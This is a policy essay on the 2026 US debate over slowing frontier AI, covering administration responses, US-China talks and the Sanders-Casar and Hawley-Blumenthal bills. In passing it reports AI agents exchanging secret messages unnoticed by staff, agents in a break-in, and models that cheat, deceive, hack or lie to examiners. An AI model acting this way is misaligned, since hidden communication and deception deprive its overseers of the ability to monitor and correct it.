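Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, objects for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and wants regulation to change the companies' incentives. But he thinks the people who profit from the race should not decide how fast it goes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors it saw a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf's argument does not depend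 on Amodei being insincere, because a sincere executive with those incentives would also be a poor choice to set the industry's speed.

Palihapitiya's objection would lead to fewer rules, while Karpf's would lead to rules written by someone other than the AI companies. Amodei has moved toward Karpf's position. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one defecting company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely. His proposals would give the government the final decision on a dangerous model.

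The companies would still have considerable influence over that decision, because they know the most about the models and employ many of the people who can test them. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the country needs AI expertise that AI companies do not own. Anthropic has also promised substantial money to promote its June proposals, and this will not reassure people who think the industry is writing its own rules.

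For now, the companies decide by default how fast to develop AI. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Cohen expects him to veto whatever Democrats pass. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its delay of a training run apply only to Anthropic, which can end either at any time.

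## The White House and Republican leaders who refused a slowdown

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on Saturday, 12 September 2026. By Sunday night, President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, had all opposed a government-led slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar position over the following week. Trump said the danger was a hoax, whereas Johnson accepted that AI needed guardrails. Sacks and Bessent told the companies to slow themselves down if they were so worried.

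### Trump, Johnson and Sacks on 13 September

When reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He said "we can put guardrails" on AI but did not name any, and he blamed "negative forces" for warning of things "that won't happen". Three days earlier, he had dismissed the fear of human extinction (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026).

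"Whoever wins AI wins" is a short version of the claim that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger a pause averts. Trump can make that claim easily because he puts the danger close to zero, but then he doesn't need the China argument. If AI cannot escape control, there is much less reason to pause, whatever China does. Competition with China explains why Trump wants AI to advance quickly, but it gives people who are worried about AI no reason to think that speed is safe. The closest he came to giving them a reason was suggesting that winning would itself help with the risks. That could be true if the winner then used some of its lead time to work on safety, which is roughly Amodei's plan, but Trump didn't offer to do this.

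NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Johnson appeared on CNN the same day and ruled out a moratorium because "China will overlap us". He assumed that China would overtake the United States during a pause. He did not deny the danger, and told the Associated Press that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away". He wanted industry leaders to meet and work out these measures together.

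His premise is a defensible argument against a long moratorium, since most estimates of the American lead are short. He also applied it to ordinary legislation, saying that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". That claim is harder to defend, because the rules would have to slow American companies a great deal. To erase a three-month lead within a year, they would have to slow the companies by a quarter while China continued at full speed. To erase a lead of six and a half months, they would have to slow them by more than half. Requiring outside tests and incident reports would hardly have that effect, but a legal limit on the industry's pace might, because it is meant to slow the companies.

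Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered Amodei and Altman on X with "go ahead". He wrote that he could not see what they saw in the lab, but would support their decision if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He also told them to "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission or that their motives were purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to enormous liability.

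NPR's quotations from those posts do not mention China. Sacks left open whether the danger was real and defended light regulation by arguing that the companies already have the power and a financial reason to be careful. He is right about a company acting alone, since nobody stopped Anthropic from delaying its next training run in November. But Amodei wanted the companies to slow down together, and he had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver for that purpose. The companies do need the government's permission for some kinds of joint restraint, and a company that slows down alone can expect its competitors to pass it.

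Sacks's reply also fits badly with the China argument. If every leading American lab took his advice, China would gain as many months as it would from a law that slowed them just as much. Anyone who thinks a slower American frontier would let China win the AI race should urge the labs not to slow down. Perhaps Sacks expected the labs to ignore his advice, or perhaps he objects to government control of AI more than to losing time.

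### The "hoax" posts and the response from Beijing

On Monday, 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. Later that day he phoned in to a Los Angeles conference where Nvidia's Jensen Huang was speaking and told the audience that robots were not going to take over the world (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). By then, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also backed Amodei's appeal, according to Garekar.

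In another post Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks had just accused Amodei of regulatory capture. The two accusations conflict, since rules that bankrupt Anthropic cannot also entrench it. If Trump is right about the rules' effect, the executives who asked for them look more sincere.

In the same post, Trump addressed the first premise of the China argument, that China would not stop. He wrote that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but he did not say where Xi had said it, as Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) points out. Better evidence came the same day, when Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded to the American calls for a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering" and confrontation.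 Beijing had publicly declined to join a slowdown, but no American official had made it an offer, and Amodei's essay paired its proposed slowdown with tighter limits on selling chips to China.

Two days later the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made that pairing its main point. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who argue that both American camps want to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said the companies had become nervous as they watched Chinese models improve. He said a leader struggling to keep its position wants "everyone else to slow down", and predicted that no company would slow down itself.

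The description fits Amodei's plan fairly well, because he wants China to stay behind, but it fits Sacks poorly, since his posts were about American companies and their lawyers. It also leaves out Americans who want a treaty that binds both countries equally, and Qi quotes nobody who disagrees. The article is more useful as a sign of how the proposal looks from Beijing. In the game described earlier, mutual restraint can be stable if each side expects the other to keep to it. If Chinese officials share Ma's view that American companies will keep running while asking others to stop, they will probably keep running too.

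### Bessent and the companies' responsibility

At an event on 8 September, before Amodei's essay appeared, Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He assumed that a Chinese lead would be worse than anything a pause could prevent, and he stated this even more strongly than Trump did.

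Unlike Trump, he didn't say the risks were imaginary. On 21 September he told CNBC that the government would not give the AI companies a "liability shield". He imagined a lab whose staff warned of a 10% chance of extinction while its managers asked to be freed from liability. He called that good business for the labs but bad business for Americans, as Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said the labs "can slow down any time they want to". When an interviewer asked him in early October about executives who fear losing control of their models, he said, "Well, then they should slow down," according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

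Bessent was therefore willing to accept a slowdown if the labs chose it. His position has the same problem as Sacks's reply. A voluntary slowdown reduces the country's lead as much as a compulsory one of the same size, and it is less likely to happen because each lab fears the others.

Liability could narrow that gap by making recklessness expensive, and it works best when the company can pay for the harm. A lab that might owe a billion dollars after a cyberattack has a good reason to prevent one. That reason weakens once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, because its shareholders can't lose more than that. In Amodei's example, a swarm of agents causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would bankrupt most companies. In the extinction case that Bessent mentioned, nobody would be left to sue. Bessent has a fair argument against excusing the labs from liability, but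 liability alone doesn't replace rules for the largest disasters.

### The House goes home

A group of Democrats made the first request for Congress to act, before Amodei made his. On 11 September, Solender (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* that they had written to the Speaker. Sam Liccardo of California drafted the letter, and Lori Trahan, Ted Lieu and George Whitesides backed it, according to InternetUA's *Конгресмени-демократи закликали спікера Джонсона скасувати перерву через ШІ* (2026). They cited recent warnings from current and former Anthropic researchers. The House was due to sit for one more week and then leave until 9 November, after the midterm elections. The signers wanted it to stay until it had advanced bipartisan safeguards.

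They did not ask for a pause. They wrote that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but not about the need for Congress to act, as quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The bills they named would preserve humans' ability to slow or shut down AI systems and would create a national regulatory framework. Most supporters of the China argument could vote for either bill without changing their views on China. Lieu had said in July that Congress should balance guardrails against innovation given the race with China. He added that he could not name a law with any AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026).

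By 17 September, 107 House Democrats, about half the party's members in the chamber, had signed the appeal, according to Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026). Johnson did not cancel the recess. He said that week that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report that Qi cites. The House left early, and by 18 September its members were away until after the elections, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*.

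Johnson's warning about China was only part of the reason for the standstill. It gave him a respectable reason for a delay that he might well have chosen anyway. Boudreaux (2026) reported in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* that leaders of both parties had received June's bipartisan draft coolly, saying they wanted something more complete. No such bill had appeared by August. Congress was also short of time. At the start of September, Wu reported in Semafor that House Republicans expected to finish only must-pass bills such as the annual defense bill. Mike Simpson, an Idaho Republican, doubted that the House could even debate AI data centers before the end of the year.

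### The Trump–Xi summit

While Congress was leaving, Bessent was preparing to discuss AI with China. On 16 September he said the United States was open to talks on "avoiding shared risks", including risks from open and closed models. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, also noted that the administration had flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down. Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York that weekend. China's state news agency called the exchanges candid and constructive, according to Zhang (2026), in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*. Bessent later told Axios that they had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and the risk of terrorists or other non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks.

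The Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank that had opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws, had already proposed going further. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written by Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz and published on 10 September, urged both governments to use the September talks to set up a way of defining urgent safety concerns, to share AI research and to explore other possible agreements. The three analysts hoped this would give the two countries room to keep AI under human control while they continued to compete.

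The proposal was for talks about pacing, so Washington could have accepted it without slowing anything down. It addresses the fourth premise of the China argument, that nobody can reach a verifiable agreement in time. Inspectors cannot check a limit until both sides agree on what it covers, so shared definitions are a sensible place to start. Sharing research is harder to win support for, because knowledge that makes a model safer can also make it more capable.

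Trump and Xi met in Washington the following week, during a three-day state visit. Trump said afterward that they "didn't spend that much time" on AI. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human control", which is much less than the promise Trump had attributed to him on 14 September.

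The governments did announce two agreements at the end of the visit, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American version calls these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" only because Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and had announced that week that his administration would replace it with "super intelligence". The dialogue covers AI in general and is not specifically about the superhuman systems that the 2025 statement called for prohibiting.

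Neither agreement limits what anyone may train. An incident channel could still help in a crisis. For example, if runaway agents from one country attacked computers in the other, the victims would have to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) thought such working-level steps were worthwhile even without a breakthrough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty plan also includes a secure channel between officials as an early step.

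### A lead that is both large and narrow

On 26 September Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to work with China on AI. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

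Two weeks earlier, Johnson had refused a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. So Republican leaders argued against cooperating because the US lead was large, and against pausing because it was vulnerable. Suppose, for illustration, that "a lot" means 18 months, rather than the three months estimated earlier. In both cases, China works at full speed unless it has agreed to pause.

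| US lead beforehand | After the US pauses alone for six months | After both pause for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months behind | 3 months ahead |
| 18 months | 12 months ahead | 18 months ahead |

If Trump is right about the lead, the United States could pause alone for six months and still be a year ahead, so Johnson's objection fails for a pause of that length. If the lead is only three months, the objection holds for a unilateral pause. It does not apply to a mutual pause, which would preserve the lead whatever its size.

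The officials used different measures. Bessent told Axios in October that Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones. Qi cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. Neither percentage converts into months. If a test is too easy for both models, they can get similar scores even when one is much more capable, and "as powerful" has no agreed unit.

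Both positions can still be right if they refer to different kinds of lead. The United States has far more computing power than China, but its best models are only months ahead. Someone could fear a unilateral pause because the lead in models is narrow, and refuse a mutual one because the advantage in chips should widen that lead over time. A mutual pause would then preserve the current lead but give up some of the expected gain. The positions are also consistent if the unilateral pause has no end date, because even an 18-month lead would be gone after 18 months. Neither Trump nor Johnson made these arguments in September, and Amodei had asked only for a slowdown that would not exceed the US lead.

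Trump's phrases "integrate" and "open it up" refer to sharing technology, not to a pause. Two countries can stop training stronger models without showing each other the ones they have. Inspections would still reveal some information, such as where the chips are and how heavily companies use them, and the leading country has more to hide. That is a reason to design the inspections carefully, but it is a stronger argument against the research sharing that the Center for American Progress proposed.

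*Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress on 15 September to encourage American open-source AI models, which anyone in China could download. His advice is compatible with Trump's only if American companies keep their strongest models closed.

A freeze usually suits whoever is ahead, as Ma pointed out in the Global Times, because it stops the others from catching up. The country behind would be agreeing to stay second, so a large American lead gives China more reason than the United States to reject a mutual pause.

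### What the administration did to particular models

In June 2026, three months before Trump called fears about AI a hoax, his administration banned two American frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials blocked the models for a couple of weeks because they feared that users could bypass the safeguards against using them for hacking, according to Garekar. The White House used export control law because the United States has no safety law written for AI.

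The episode shows that the administration does not treat the China argument as absolute. During those two weeks, the ban kept a leading American company from releasing a finished model while Chinese companies could keep releasing theirs. The ban would barely have changed the American lead in research, because the company could still train its next model. A two-week freeze on training would have shortened that lead by about half a month.

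The ban is also hard to reconcile with the word "hoax", unless Trump meant only the danger of AI escaping control. He may have, since his remarks in September were about robots taking over and humanity dying, and a government can dismiss those fears while worrying about a tool that helps foreign hackers. The ban would then be based on the same concern as the China argument, that American technology will strengthen an adversary. Jason Matheny had used a similar concern in 2023 to make the best case he could for a pause.

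The administration may also have had less principled motives. It had clashed with Anthropic repeatedly, and Scribner notes that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. When officials can use a power without published criteria, people may suspect them of using it against companies they dislike. Amodei later tried to address this by proposing a defined procedure for the regulator. Trump prefers discretion, and in the "High IQ" post he boasted of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He also said his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing bad things, but gave no examples.

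If he is right about his powers, he could slow frontier AI development without Congress, much as Steve Bannon urged at the Pro-Human Assembly the next day. He probably has less power than he claims. Export control law exists to keep technology out of foreign hands, so it is a plausible basis for stopping a model from spreading but a much weaker one for stopping a company from training a model in its own data center.

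For most models, the administration's safety policy is voluntary. An executive order that Trump signed in June lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. Curi and Caputo report that he also appeared at the G7 that month with leading AI executives to discuss an American-led effort on global AI standards. In October, Bessent called the arrangement "safe acceleration". He said the reviews were still voluntary but that the government reserved the right to intervene if a lab pressed ahead despite safety concerns.

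That threat makes the system stricter than its written rules, because a company that expects a ban may submit to a review and delay a release without an order. But the threat works on only one product at a time, and only when officials know about the problem. OpenAI's staff did not notice for months that the company's agents had a shared message board, so a government that relies on companies to volunteer their models could easily miss something similar. The outside evaluators that the White House recommended in its later accord could catch more of these problems.

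### From October to December

After the summit, Bessent moved further toward cooperation with China, but not toward a pause. On 3 October he criticized "alarmism" about AI but agreed that safe development and more work with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). He told Axios he would propose a procedure for each country to notify the other when something goes wrong with AI, and he expected Beijing to accept it.

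He thought Chinese officials had become more worried about their own companies' models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. He mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He was describing Chinese officials' views from the outside, and he had an interest in presenting his talks as promising. Still, if he is right, China has a reason to restrain its open models even if it doesn't trust the United States or believe that AI could end humanity. Restricting their release would also slow the spread of Chinese AI abroad, a result American officials want anyway.

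On 11 November Bessent announced that the new dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The dialogue officially covers the risks and benefits of AI, a subject broad enough to include the pace of AI development if either government raises it. The two presidents had also agreed in September to meet twice more that year, in Shenzhen in November and at the G20 summit in Florida.

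The Democratic victory in that month's elections weakened Johnson more than Trump, because from January a Republican Speaker will no longer decide which AI bills reach the House floor. Democrats would still need many Republican votes to override a veto, and Republican leaders spent September warning that regulation would help China.

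## The Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, in the week of the Trump–Xi summit, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would make it a crime to build superintelligence in the United States, which is roughly what the signers of the 2025 statement had asked for. It would also stop American companies from training new frontier models until a new federal department had written rules for them. Both parts would apply whether or not China did anything similar.

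### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

In speeches, the sponsors usually describe their target as AI that nobody can control. Casar called it AI that "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off" in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. But the legal definition doesn't require that the AI be uncontrollable. A company that proved it could control a superintelligence, as the 2025 statement requires, would still be breaking the law, and only Congress could lift the ban.

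The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. GPT-4 passed that mark in 2023. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had all its staff and had written clear rules. From then on, companies could develop or sell such systems only if the department had granted them a charter. They would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

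People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A court could dissolve companies that break it, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". In their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The technology blogger Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contrasts these penalties with the European Union's AI law, which relies on fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A rich company can treat a fine as a business expense, but its executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves.

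### One model's path through the new department

Consider a hypothetical model called Heron, which an American company plans to train using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. On 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the training would take about three months and would cross the 10²⁵ limit on the third day.

If the law took effect before Heron's training began, the company would have to wait for the department. It could train smaller models in the meantime and would have a strong reason to make them as capable as possible. As training methods improve, a model just under the limit in 2027 might be far stronger than one well over it in 2023.

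Once the department has opened and granted a charter, the company submits its plan for Heron and begins training, with the department monitoring the model throughout. In the second month, tests show that Heron gives biologists real help in designing a pathogen and that it lies to its examiners. Both abilities are on the sponsors' list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", as is a system's ability to modify its own functions.

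It isn't clear whether Heron would then be illegal or need repair, because descriptions of the bill differ. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, and under the sponsors' early summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A strict ban could also reach products already on sale, since Amodei says that current models cheat, deceive and hack. Repair is the more practical rule, but someone would have to establish that the model has stopped lying rather than learned to lie more carefully.

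The list is also broad. Ganglani points out that automatically tuning a model's training settings, a routine practice, is a weak form of self-improvement. Similarly, a model that bluffs at poker is deceiving humans. The department would have to say how much of each ability counts, and those thresholds might matter more to most companies than the ban on superintelligence.

Now suppose the company fixes Heron and asks for final approval. The department tests it on 200 kinds of mental work. Heron beats the average adult on 150 of them, the average professional in the relevant field on 90, and the best living expert on 40. Compared with the average adult, it exceeds human performance on most tasks, so it is a superintelligence and the department must supervise its destruction. By either of the other standards, it is an ordinary advanced model that the department could approve. The choice of tasks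 matters just as much, because a list full of mathematics and coding would favor Heron more than one full of negotiation and childcare.

The signers of the 2025 statement set a much higher threshold, objecting to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's early summary set a lower threshold than their current wording does. They would have banned systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that would have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well. Axios reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The later wording leaves more room for such models, but Brockman's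 remark makes it hard to be as confident as Ganglani that nothing on the market meets the definition.

Ganglani also worries that the word "or" in the definition might make a narrow model count as superintelligent if it could cause a catastrophe by designing a pathogen. That seems less likely under the wording Stan reports, which requires that the system be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, because a design tool needs a person to do the rest. The list of precursors covers such a tool more directly.

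A company might discover only after training a model that the model was illegal. The early summary applies the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause, and in criminal law an attempt normally requires intent. A team that hadn't expected its model to be illegal would then have a defense, but would lose it if it saw the test results and continued.

### From the August letter to the bill

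Sanders had already tried to slow AI by other means. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed halting data center construction. A release from his Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a bill he introduced in June to give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies. Both proposals grew out of his long-standing complaint that a few billionaires control the technology. By August he was writing mainly about humans losing control of AI.

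On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, telling them to honor their promises to stop. He cited the Hugging Face break-in and that week's news that AI had helped create new viruses. He also quoted the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He wrote that if the companies did not act, he and his colleagues in the Senate would.

The letter doesn't mention China. Sanders was asking three American companies to pause by themselves, and he cited in support the July statement in which lab employees asked for a way to slow AI development. He fairly described the statement as a call for a "pause button", but the signers wanted the ability to pause if necessary, not the immediate pause he was requesting.

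On the same day, Casar led 18 members of Congress in asking Speaker Johnson to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A month later, Johnson refused to cancel the House recess, which left little chance of hearings before the elections.

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, they argued that voluntary promises had failed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the release from Sanders' office, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sending each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and says that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to keep its word. That was a little harsh on OpenAI, which had paused training during the summer and slowed its work on Astra. But OpenAI released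 Astra that same day, so Sanders could reasonably conclude that the companies would not stop for long.

### China and the treaty clause

The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors also want to coordinate with allies and use export controls to keep anyone else from building it. The American restrictions would not depend on any of these efforts succeeding, so the bill would impose a unilateral pause while the government sought a mutual ban.

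The agreements would cover only superintelligence, but the pause would stop American companies from training any model above 10²⁵ operations. China could sign a treaty and still train models as large as Heron, provided they stayed below the line for superintelligence, while American companies would have to wait for their department to open.

The China argument is therefore much stronger against the pause than against the ban. The ban would not put the United States at a disadvantage until an American company was close to building superintelligence, while the pause would reduce the American lead from its first day. If the pause lasted a year and China worked at full speed, a lead of three months would become a deficit of nine, and a lead of six and a half months would become a deficit of five and a half. If China worked at half speed, the United States would end up between three months behind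 and half a month ahead.

A year might be optimistic, because a Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire scarce experts away from companies that pay them far more, and then write rules for a technology that few people understand. The Department of Homeland Security was running within months of Congress creating it in November 2002, but it took over agencies that already existed. Opponents of regulation can often weaken a new agency by leaving its posts empty. Under this bill, that would prolong the pause, so a president who wanted to end it would have to fill the posts, though he could choose people who would write very weak rules.

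The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that promotes innovation, attacked the bill as soon as Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that China would not stop "simply because the United States does" and that the bill would give Beijing a decisive lead "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks" (ITIF, 2026). Castro is probably right that China would continue during a unilateral pause, and a disaster caused by a Chinese model could still reach Americans. But "nothing" is too strong, because fewer companies would be racing and there would be fewer chances for one to lose control. The Hugging Face agents, for example, were American. Castro also called the worst risks speculative, and anyone who agrees has little reason to want a pause even if China joins it.

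Sanders answers the China argument by pointing to Cold War diplomacy. The Associated Press quotes him saying that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", was smart enough to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist, and work out a nuclear treaty. He thinks the United States and China can do the same. Casar likewise compares a worldwide ban to the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

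The comparison is a good reply to the claim that rivals cannot make deals, since the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little. It gives much less support to pausing first, because the United States spent about four years deploying intermediate-range missiles in Europe before Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 that both countries would destroy theirs. On that precedent, Sanders should offer China a pause but let American companies keep working until Beijing accepts.

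Nonproliferation is a somewhat better analogy for the ban. The nuclear agreements had to let five countries keep weapons that others promised not to acquire, which many of the others resented. No country has a superintelligence yet, so a ban could treat everyone equally. But inspectors looking for nuclear weapons can search for uranium and plutonium, whereas finding chips wouldn't by itself show a violation, because companies use the same chips for permitted and forbidden models.

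Roll Call reports that Casar himself acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies set limits based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a sound argument for government rules, but it does not address what China would do during an American pause.

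Supporters of the bill could make the better argument that a binding American law might persuade Beijing that Washington took the danger seriously. The Chinese analysts quoted in the Global Times suspected that American companies would ask others to slow down while pressing ahead themselves. A law would be much harder to dismiss than a proposal from a chief executive. But by passing it, the United States would already have given up what it could otherwise have offered Beijing in exchange.

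### Who endorsed it and who stayed away

The Associated Press reported that several current employees of AI companies supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, said the present course would most likely end in existential catastrophe.

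These employees' support is evidence that some insiders also fear the technology, especially since a pause would interrupt their employers' work. But it is weak evidence of how common their view is inside the companies. The executives who wanted a slower pace had not asked for a pause.

The bill began with very little visible support in Congress. The Associated Press and Roll Call name only Sanders and Casar as sponsors in their reports on the launch, although 107 House Democrats had just asked Johnson to keep the House in session to work on AI. That request was evidently much easier to support than a bill that would jail people for building superintelligence. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so he is well placed to recruit more supporters on the left, but Republicans are harder to recruit.

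Some people who share the sponsors' fears also held back from supporting the bill, and emphasized restraint that China would share. Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said the sponsors "deserve credit" but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier he had urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded on the day of the launch by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

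Democrats who may run for president in 2028 also chose smaller steps that week. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had just ordered his state to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

A year before the Sanders–Casar bill, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which relies on testing advanced models. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing program, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill.

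According to LegisTrack, developers would have to take part in testing and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The testers would estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Congress Docket's list of such incidents includes loss of control, scheming by the model, threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that adversaries will turn the model into a weapon.

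Heron would also exceed this limit, but the company could start training it without permission and release it even after a bad test result. The bill forbids a developer to deploy an advanced model unless it has complied with its duties to the program. Those duties require the developer to participate and disclose information, but they don't require the model to pass. The bill could therefore block a model whose maker refused to cooperate, while a cooperative company with a dangerous model would mostly face embarrassment and any further action by Congress.

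The minimum fine for breaking the rule is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A company as well funded as OpenAI could afford that for a long time.

The program would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it, and its results would help lawmakers decide on permanent rules. The sponsors also want the government to consider intervening at the national level if AI approaches superintelligence. This is a cautious response to disagreement about the risk, because Congress would collect evidence before choosing how much to restrict. Its weakness is that, if AI research is automated, a model could become dangerous long before Congress read the reports and passed another law.

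In January 2025 Hawley proposed cutting off trade in AI technology between the US and China, and six months later he voted with nearly all the Senate to remove the ban on state AI laws. He evidently sees no conflict between opposing China and regulating American companies. His testing bill need not create one, since the companies could keep training while the government examined their models.

### Other ways to stop a model

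The data center bill would work indirectly, by halting the construction and expansion of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects, according to Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Heron's developer could still train it on the chips it already had, but its successor might need a larger cluster, which the company could not build. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, which would slow China somewhat and give other governments a reason to adopt similar laws.

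The bill that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were discussing in September would apply at a later stage. The company could train Heron, but the government could stop its release.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | Binds the United States alone? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar | Training with 10²⁵ operations or more; superintelligence of any size | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes, while officials seek a worldwide ban | Introduced in September; not law |
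| Hawley–Blumenthal | Deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department tests; Congress decides on later rules | Yes | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025; not law |
| Data center moratorium | Building or expanding an AI data center | Congress, by passing further laws | Yes, with limits on chip exports | Introduced in both chambers; not law |
| Cruz–Thune–Klobuchar | Releasing a model judged unsafe | The government, subject to a federal court | Yes | Under negotiation in September, without published text; not law |

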